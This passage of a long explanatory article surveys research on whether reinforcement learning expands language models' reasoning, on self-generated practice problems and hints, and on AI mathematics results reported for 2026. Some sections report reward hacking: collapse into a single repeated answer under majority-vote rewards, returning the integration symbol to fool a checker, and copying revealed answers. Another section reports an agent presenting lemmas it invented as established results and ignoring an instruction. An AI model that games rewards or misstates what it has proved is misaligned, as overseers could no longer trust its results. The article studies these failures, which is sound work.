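| Kind of problem | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
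| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%) but higher from about four attempts onward. Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of the boundary.

That claim rests on few questions. The trained model solved five dependent-search questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems also went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, although the training was unrelated to mathematics. The contrast with imitation is better supported, because the model trained with reinforcement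 learning did better on nine of the ten questions where it and the imitation-trained model differed.

The study also makes the two sides harder to distinguish, because selection moved the boundary it measured. Both the base model and the trained one stopped benefiting after about two searches, so training had not taught longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted probability toward the strategies the base model already had that more often led to a right answer.

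### What pass@k can and can't show

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. Leaving out an ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. On the hardest grade-school problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing therefore inflates both models' scores, but there is no sign in these small samples that it accounts for the base model's lead.

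Better formatting can also be mistaken for better ability. Chen and colleagues counted a solution as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, which raised the base model's scores on every test set. Some of the apparent gain from training, especially early on, comes from learning to put the answer where it will be graded.

No finite number of failures can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, one can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The same uncertainty affects counts of newly solvable problems. A problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, so some problems will go unsolved in one batch and be solved in the next even if the model hasn't changed.

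A model's reasoning boundary, meaning the set of problems it can solve within k attempts, is informative only when k is limited. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling and unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit, and no training could expand the boundary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability at each step, which excludes some solutions however many attempts the model gets. The measured boundary therefore depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings as well as on the model.

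It is more useful to ask how much computation a model needs to solve a problem than whether training gave it a new ability. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts, writing 10,000 tokens each time, produces an average of ten billion tokens per solution. That is a lot of computation even if a program can check the answers. Training that raises the success rate to one in a hundred reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

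### Composing skills the model already has

Strategies are often new combinations of old parts, a case that the choice between old and new strategies leaves out. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this with tasks that no training text could have contained. They invented functions that change strings of letters, for example by reversing or repeating them, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. The model first learned each function separately, with the definition visible. They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the result of applying one function to the output of another.

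Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included pairs of functions, the model also learned to handle longer combinations it had never practised. Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to the same kind of problem didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on habits, provided the model already knew the game's basic operations.

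The results also suggest why Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up with trained ones. As k increased, the base model closed the gap on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, but the trained model stayed well ahead on combinations of three or more, even at high k. Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k makes training look as if it only selects existing strategies when the base model can already solve the test problems fairly often.

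*Select and Improve* (2026) found a further condition in experiments where models solved chains of small algebra problems. If fine-tuning had included a few two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it produced no improvement, even though the models could solve each part. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, as it did in Qu's experiments with digit strings, and that only some base models ever combine skills by chance.

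The gains can be large when training includes combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. In models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, training on two-part problems led to accuracy on three-part problems 10 to 29 points higher than training on single problems did.

Longer problems may only require more of the same steps, however. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from structure by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree. Models learned balanced expressions, like (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right, like a − (b × (c + d)). They also solved problems whose tree shapes did not appear in training, so they had learned more than how to produce longer solutions.

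*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes uncertainty about what the base model has seen by training a small model from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. It then applies reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Success is much rarer when a problem requires a step or method the model lacks. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but models usually failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that called for a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Combining skills worked better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested coding. Models that had learned to simulate separate kinds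 of motion went from almost no success to 60–70% on unseen combinations, but success on qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero. The paper suggests that combinations were easier in coding because code for two kinds of motion can simply be merged, while combining two mathematical skills may require inventing a step that joins them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar limit with data structures. Training on sorting data along one dimension helped only slightly with a two-dimensional version that needed new operations, while training directly on that version helped much more.

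### Knowing how and knowing when

Counting solved problems can't show what training changed inside a model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of training by steering a base model as it worked through problems.

They first used each trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the base model more likely to behave that way when added to its internal state. They then had the base model write solutions. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used the trained model's internal activity to choose which vector to add.

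If the steered base model does nearly as well as the trained one, the base model must already have been able to do most of what the trained model does, and needed to learn only when to do it. For the largest models, the results depended on how the trained model was trained.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Test | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
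| Reinforcement learning | Grade-school problems | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Grade-school problems | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all the models and three tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, it was applied to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Both the behavior and its timing mattered. Choosing a category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two model pairs tested, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

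The "when" in this experiment is complex, because the trained model reads the problem and the partial solution at every step and can use everything it learned to decide where to intervene. Its predictions also helped determine the vectors and their strength. A quarter of the average gap remained, and half of the gap remained for the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder tests, so training may also have added something new. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean the vectors didn't capture what those models had learned very well. The tests covered only mathematics.

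### What each side can now claim

Those who favor selection can argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only final answers, mostly makes small and medium-sized models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The models often lose some rare solutions in the process. The steering results and Zhai and colleagues' account of their agents also support this view, with different kinds of evidence.

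Those who favor expansion can argue that the loss comes from how developers train, and that training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails in any practical number of attempts. Their best evidence comes from mazes and invented functions, where prior exposure is unlikely or impossible. But the clearest successes used partial credit or practice at combining skills, and neither side has shown reinforcement learning producing a qualitatively new kind of solution from final-answer rewards alone. None of the models in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters, so the limits may differ for frontier systems, which have larger repertoires and train for longer.

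Even if reinforcement learning only selects among existing strategies, it can greatly improve a model's performance. Suppose a proof requires six decisions, and at each one the model has ten familiar strategies to choose from, only one of which works. If it chooses at random, it gets all six right once in a million attempts. If it learns to choose correctly 80% of the time, it gets all six right in 26% of its attempts. Training has added no new strategies, but the model can now find a proof that was previously out of practical reach.

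## Models that practise on problems they make themselves

A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts will almost never receive the reward that could teach it to find the proof more often. Pólya advised people stuck on a problem to find an auxiliary problem, solve it and come back. Several research groups have built this advice into training by having the model write easier or related problems, practise on them, and then return to the one it couldn't solve.

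### Why a model learns nothing from constant failure

The usual training algorithm learns from each attempt's advantage over the rest of its group. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write the advantage as

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_n)/n

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight are right. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing methods learn nothing from either kind of problem.

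Suppose a model solves a hard integral once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes eight attempts at a time, about one batch in 1,250 will contain a success. An easier integral that it solves 30% of the time gives a useful mix of right and wrong answers in 94% of batches. If practice on easier integrals raises its success rate on the hard one to 5%, a third of the batches on the hard integral will contain a success, and the model can then learn from that integral directly. This works only if the easier integrals exercise skills that the hard one requires.

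Models often fail every attempt at a problem. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the roughly 17,000 problems in a training set. Rewarding the model for less predictable text made its output more and more random, and it solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

### Variants of a contest problem

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind entered in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-known early system to practise on variants. It combines a language model with the reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, and it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. Its general training used 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the *Nature* paper that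 described the system that November.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains what AlphaProof does with a hard target problem. AlphaProof generates a large set of variants of the target, then stops training on the 80 million general statements and trains only on the target and its variants. Each proof that Lean accepts makes AlphaProof more likely to produce similar proofs. AlphaProof also looks for disproofs, so it can practise on false variants too.

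Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that, during the contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problems until it found full solutions. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined 28 points out of 42. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The score doesn't show how much training on the variations helped beyond the general training.

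### Integrals at several levels of difficulty

A smaller experiment compared training with and without variants. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, used Llama 3.2 3B and 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama couldn't. They kept 100 for the test and built the training set from the other ten:

1. A model listed ways to make an integral easier or harder, such as lowering an exponent.
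2. For each of the ten integrals, it applied a few of these changes at a time to produce easier variants, then easier variants of those, down to three levels. This gave about 500 variants per integral.
3. Llama trained by reinforcement learning on the variants. To check an answer, a program compared it with a numerical estimate of the integral over five short intervals.

Llama's accuracy on the test integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When it trained only on the ten original integrals, its accuracy never passed 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

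The comparison shows that the variants were useful, but it doesn't show that their graded difficulty was the reason, because one run had ten problems and the other about 5,000. A set of 5,000 ordinary textbook integrals might have worked as well. The grading was also rough, as an example from the paper shows:

- Original: ∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx
- Level 1: ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx
- Level 2: ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx
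- Level 3: ∫ 1/x² dx

The original's denominator is (x² + 1)², so the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1), which is the level 2 variant. The level 1 variant was supposed to be easier than the original but is considerably harder. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%. They then used AlphaProof's approach on each question the model still missed, generating about 800 variants of it and training on those alone for 100 steps. This raised the score to 90%, a gain of three or four questions.

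The 90% score includes every question the model got right at any point in those 100 steps. That is a reasonable measure for someone who has a checker and wants the answer, but Simonds and Yoshiyama point out that it isn't comparable with the 80% that OpenAI's o1 scored without a checker. The practice did beat giving the model 100 attempts. But when the model had not first trained on the old exams, it solved none of these questions even with the practice, so the variants of a single question were not enough to teach it the subject.

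### One model that sets and solves its own tasks

AlphaProof and LADDER both start from problems that people wrote. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own tasks. Each task has a short program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of the three from the other two. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 3 and 5 gives 11. Python runs the programs and checks the answers.

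The same model proposes the tasks and solves them, and it earns a reward for each role. A correct solution earns 1. A proposed task that the model solves in a fraction s of its attempts earns

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

so tasks that teach nothing earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that are barely solvable. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times earns 0.5.

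Although the model practised only on code, the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter versions rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Code models that other groups had trained on human-written problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. In the mid-training and game experiments, by contrast, stronger starting models tended to benefit less.

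The "zero" in the name refers only to the reinforcement learning, as the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human-written code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model occasionally wrote a disturbing chain of thought during this training, which they call an "uh-oh moment" and cite as a reason for work on safer training.

### Paying a teacher for the student's progress

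A task of the right difficulty may still teach nothing useful for the problems one cares about. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, therefore reward a model for writing questions that measurably help. They started with problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. In each round:

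1. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the questions for ten steps.
3. The student tries a sample of the hard problems, whose answers the researchers know. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before.
4. The student returns to its earlier state. If recent rewards have been high enough, the best-trained student becomes the new starting point instead.

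The researchers then collected the questions that had produced these promotions, between 128 and 256 in each run, and trained a fresh student on them and on half of the hard problems. On the other half of the problems from the MATH collection, its pass@32 was 18.9%, compared with 9.6% for a student trained on hard problems alone. Giving that second student four times as many attempts per problem in training raised its pass@32 by only 2.8 points. On a harder collection, training on the questions raised pass@32 by 4.2 points. These are real gains on hard problems, but single-attempt accuracy on the MATH problems rose only from 0.5% to about 2%.

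The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful problems and solving hard ones appear to be largely separate skills. The original model sometimes wrote equally useful problems, and training mainly made it do so more reliably. This resembles the selection of existing strategies that Yue and colleagues describe, except that the strategies here are for writing problems.

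Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of the promotion questions came with a fully correct solution, though 63% made mathematical sense. The student was therefore often practising on wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct solutions. They also trained three other teachers to write moderately difficult questions, without measuring the student's progress. Those teachers' solutions were correct more often (55%), but their questions helped less, and students learned little or nothing from one teacher's questions. By one measure, 128 of these teachers' questions covered about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 28 for the promotion questions.

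Existing problems, where there are any, might work just as well. The promotion questions from the MATH run gave 75% of the improvement that came from adding the 6,750 ordinary MATH training problems, and 128 of those problems chosen at random did about as well as the full set. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every reward for the teacher requires training several students.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses less compute to test whether an auxiliary problem helps. The method splits a hard problem into smaller ones and shows them, with worked solutions, to several models. The split counts as useful if at least one model then solves the original more often. On 1,250 problems that the much larger gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts, the method turned substantially more into usable training problems.

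### Giving hints instead of easier problems

A developer who has a solution to the hard problem can also show the model part of it. In POPE, the model practises on each hard problem both with and without the opening of a known solution. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Qu and colleagues lengthened the opening until the model could finish the solution, up to a quarter of the solution's length. The model writes the rest itself, and the reward still depends on the final answer. Once the model knows how to continue from a good position, it only has to learn how to reach one without the hint.

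| Contest | Ordinary training, pass@1 | POPE, pass@1 | Ordinary training, pass@16 | POPE, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 49.6% | 53.1% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.0% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 67.5% |

Qu and colleagues also tested whether easier problems could serve the same purpose, and found they couldn't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the model improved faster on them at first but ended up solving fewer. Mixing in even easier problems made the result worse.

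Their explanation is that training favors problems where the model already earns rewards. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number determines the success rate p, the rate of improvement is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.21 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and about 0.0001 for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

This seems to conflict with the results of Sundaram and colleagues. Careful selection of the easier problems can't fully explain the difference, since random MATH problems also helped their student. A likelier explanation is that their student was a weaker model with more to learn from ordinary exercises. It also finished the easier MATH problems before starting the hard ones, so the two kinds didn't compete. No experiment has yet varied these conditions separately.

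In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own hints. Given a problem and its correct answer, the model explains why the answer is right, then condenses the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge required. During training, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model makes eight more, seven of them with the hint. It gets no hints in the final test.

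Across six sets of questions, this raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 35.9% with ordinary training to 37.5%. Hints from the stronger o4-mini raised it to 39.3%. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.8 points from its own hints. Chen and colleagues also report that the share of GPQA science questions Llama got right at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 63.6% to 69.7%. But GPQA questions normally offer four choices, so random guessing would get nearly all of them right in that many attempts. The increase may mean only that the model varied its choices more.

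Hints that revealed more of the answer worked less well. Partial solutions did slightly worse than general hints, and full explanations did worse still. Giving the model the answer was the most harmful, because it learned to copy the answer without solving the problem. Hints worked best when they came only after ordinary training had leveled off and only for problems the model kept failing. Llama then scored 58.0% on MATH problems, compared with 56.9% with no hints and 53.1% with a hint on every problem.

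### Rewarding agreement

All of these methods use a checker or known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without either. Their model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. For example, if 14 solutions give the answer 12, nine give 15 and the rest give various other answers, the 14 earn a reward.

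The method worked surprisingly well at first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its average score on three contest tests. With two of the three training sets, its best score matched the one it reached when trained with the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of that level.

On the hardest set, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, even as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This earns the full reward because 32 identical answers always agree, while a model that tries to solve the problems and whose answers agree 70% of the time earns only 0.7 on average. The same thing happened on an easier set when training went on long enough.

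Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage:

- Stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers. Using 1% of the training problems for this was enough to stop near the peak.
- Take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This was more stable and worked about as well.
- Train on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and scores came close to those from training on the whole set with correct answers.

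Only the first of these needs correct answers. For the third, the researchers could pick out the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed. But the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so researchers still need some correct answers to check whether the model is improving.

### What the models did and what people did

Descriptions of these systems often say that the model teaches itself. The table shows how much of each training loop came from people.

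| Method | What the model supplied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Variants and proofs | Contest problems in formal language, and Lean as the checker |
| LADDER | Ways to change an integral, variants and solutions | Starting integrals, the numerical checker, and limits on the levels of variants |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks and solutions | Three types of task, Python as the checker, and penalties for bad formatting |
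| Teacher and student | Practice questions with answers, and the student's solutions | Hard problems with known answers, and the rule for promoting a student |
| POPE | The rest of each solution | Known solutions, and the rule for how much to reveal |
| Self-written hints | Hints and solutions | Known answers, and the rule for when to give a hint |
| Majority votes | Solutions, and the judgment of which were correct | Problems, and a small set of known answers for deciding when to stop |

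The models could do much of the work of writing practice problems, even badly, without ruining the training. Two-thirds of the promotion questions lacked a fully correct solution, yet the student improved because the researchers used other problems with known answers to decide which questions to keep. Letting the models judge correctness was riskier.

An outside checker also needs people to maintain it. Early in the LADDER work, models earned rewards by returning the integration symbol itself as the answer, and Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters to reject such answers. No model in these experiments detected and repaired such a flaw, or changed the training method. Doing so would require skill at improving AI systems as well as at solving the training problems.

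## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, some for decades. These systems are much stronger than the models in the training experiments, and they can't have recalled solutions that nobody had found. But the companies ran them to solve problems, not to study strategy, so outsiders have to infer the strategies from finished proofs, the companies' own accounts and mathematicians' comments.

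### What the companies released

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied complete, machine-checked Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. Within days, it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

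Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If people supplied only a prompt, the model must have chosen most of its approaches itself, which makes this release better evidence of learned strategy than the larger efforts that people steered.

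That evidence is thin, though, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. For the rest, it published only the finished argument, which leaves out the failures. Readers can't tell from a proof that S(n) ≤ 2 − 1/n, for example, whether its author first got stuck on S(n) < 2. The mathematician Henry Wilton, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Readers can work out an overall failure rate from the total of 4,000, but they can't tell which kinds of problem the model couldn't solve.

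Google DeepMind had published a smaller but better documented effort in May. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators and solved nine. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It wrote its proofs in Lean, and the researchers kept its incomplete attempts.

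The best-known result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, so it will take mathematicians a long time to work out which ideas mattered.

### The Euler equations as an auxiliary problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations looks like a direct use of Pólya's advice to solve an auxiliary problem first. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, the equations are

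∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which lack the friction that tends to smooth the flow.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff set agents to work on September 1 on every open Millennium Prize problem and on several "easier" problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for those equations in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. About 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes blowup, with a smooth outside force, 88 hours after the first agents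 had started and no more than about 38 hours after the Euler result.

People made the main strategic choices. Staff picked the Euler problem, decided that its solution made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and assigned some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others for a blowup. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass each group's most useful insights to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one researcher compared this role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Mathematicians widely saw Euler as a step toward Navier–Stokes, according to Scientific American, so it was not an unusual choice.

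It is also unclear how much the Euler proof contributed to the later Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on both problems with Alpöge, using an approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, while its Euler proof, by OpenAI's account, used totally different means. If so, the Navier–Stokes method probably did not come mainly from OpenAI's Euler proof. Solving Euler may have helped mostly by showing staff where to concentrate their computing power.

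Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The Navier–Stokes agents also wrote about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. Staff switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the run. Any of these changes could explain the result, and no one has repeated the run without the Euler solution.

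### A stronger conjecture

In October, OpenAI also announced a computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other famous conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, the latter of which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Proving one strong statement and getting two others from it resembles the inventor's paradox.

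But the inventor's paradox applies when a solver wants a weaker statement and chooses to prove a stronger one. Local smoothing was already a well-known conjecture in its own right, and mathematicians knew that it would imply the other two. A model that was simply asked to prove it would have produced the same theorem without making any strategic choice. Part of the Kakeya problem had even been solved before local smoothing, since Liu lists the four-dimensional case among the results of October 6.

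A better place to look for this strategy is inside proofs. Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that people attempting an induction often look for a stronger statement that works better as the inductive hypothesis, as in the proof about S(n). A model may do this hundreds of times in a long argument, whether or not the main theorem it proves is stronger than the one it set out to prove.

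### Finding another route

The October release also included an answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers. The question is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers.

The natural plan was to carry the old result over. Suppose there were a polynomial P such that a fraction x is a whole number exactly when

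P(x, y₁, ..., yₙ) = 0

has a solution in fractions y₁ to yₙ. Adding this condition for each unknown would turn any question about whole-number solutions into one about fractions. An algorithm for fractions could then answer the whole-number question, which is impossible. But nobody could find such a polynomial. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof avoids the need for one, and it relies on two other new theorems from the same release.

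This case shows more of a strategy than local smoothing does, because the model proved the theorem using a different approach from the one on which others had got stuck. It also proved two further theorems to support the main one, which fits Pólya's description of auxiliary problems. But the published proof doesn't show whether the model recognized that the old approach wouldn't work, or tried several approaches and wrote up the one that did.

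People sometimes report how a model helped choose an approach. In August, Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger published a solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, an inequality about matrices. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records that they credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and supplying one of the leads, and said that they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves. This nearly reverses the division of labor in the Navier–Stokes effort, where people made the main strategic choices and the agents found the proof. In May, Gowers saw a public model do both parts. He wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) that it produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him.

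### What unfinished proofs reveal

Google DeepMind's agent leaves a clearer record of its work because Lean allows proofs with gaps. The agent writes a proof sketch with placeholders for some steps, then tries to fill them in. AlphaProof, which practised on variants of contest problems in 2024, can help with individual steps.

One of the nine Erdős problems concerns how common certain sums are. Each sum adds a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The agent proved that these sums have a lower density of zero, meaning that, however far one counts, there are later points where they make up an arbitrarily small share of the numbers so far. Its proof uses powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, such as 243 and 256. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe an episode in which AlphaProof proved every remaining step but one. The agent split that step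 into three simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved the rest. For a problem in algebraic geometry, the proof depended on reformulating a central function.

These examples show decomposition and reformulation in use on open problems, but people had suggested some of this. The software around the model added instructions at random, including "decompose unsolved goals" and "try a completely new approach."

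In its most promising unsuccessful sketches, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other sketches, it relied on lemmas that it had invented but described as established results.

Gowers noticed a similar habit in ChatGPT. When it couldn't answer a question, it often responded that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without obvious progress. So these models can restate and divide problems, but they can misjudge whether doing so has brought them closer to a solution. GPT-4o showed the same weakness when choosing rewrites for much easier problems.

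### Knowledge, speed and a sense of direction

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers observed that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by examples or counterexamples. These problems included the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps.

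That pattern did not last. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gowers was discussing the most famous results and the count covers all of them. But several of the most celebrated October results were proofs of general statements, as was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Gowers doubted that models have a special talent for counterexamples. He suggested that they instead benefit from drawing on an enormous amount of mathematics and working fast enough to try many unlikely ideas until one succeeds. Some ways of finding examples suit these advantages, such as testing a stock of standard objects or picking an object at random. Others depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress, such as leaving an object unspecified and using the attempted proof to work out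 which properties it needs.

Gowers calls this judgment a "nose" for progress, and thought that models did not yet have as much of it as people. Good judgment prunes the search, leaving fewer options to try at each step. If every step offers ten options, a solver that works a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time, because 10⁶ is a million. If good judgment leaves two options at each step, the same speedup lets it search about 20 steps deeper, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Gowers thought that fast models might be under little pressure to learn to prune until they met problems too deep for their speed.

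The results in the October release are hard to explain by speed alone. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If testing an idea takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough to test 20,000 ideas. That would cover every path of four steps with ten options at each step, but not every path of five. Either the solved problems needed few unfamiliar steps, or the model discarded most bad paths early. The first explanation remains possible because the release omits about 3,600 problems that the model attempted but failed to solve, and the problems it includes may be those for which a short search was enough.

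### Old tricks and new constructions

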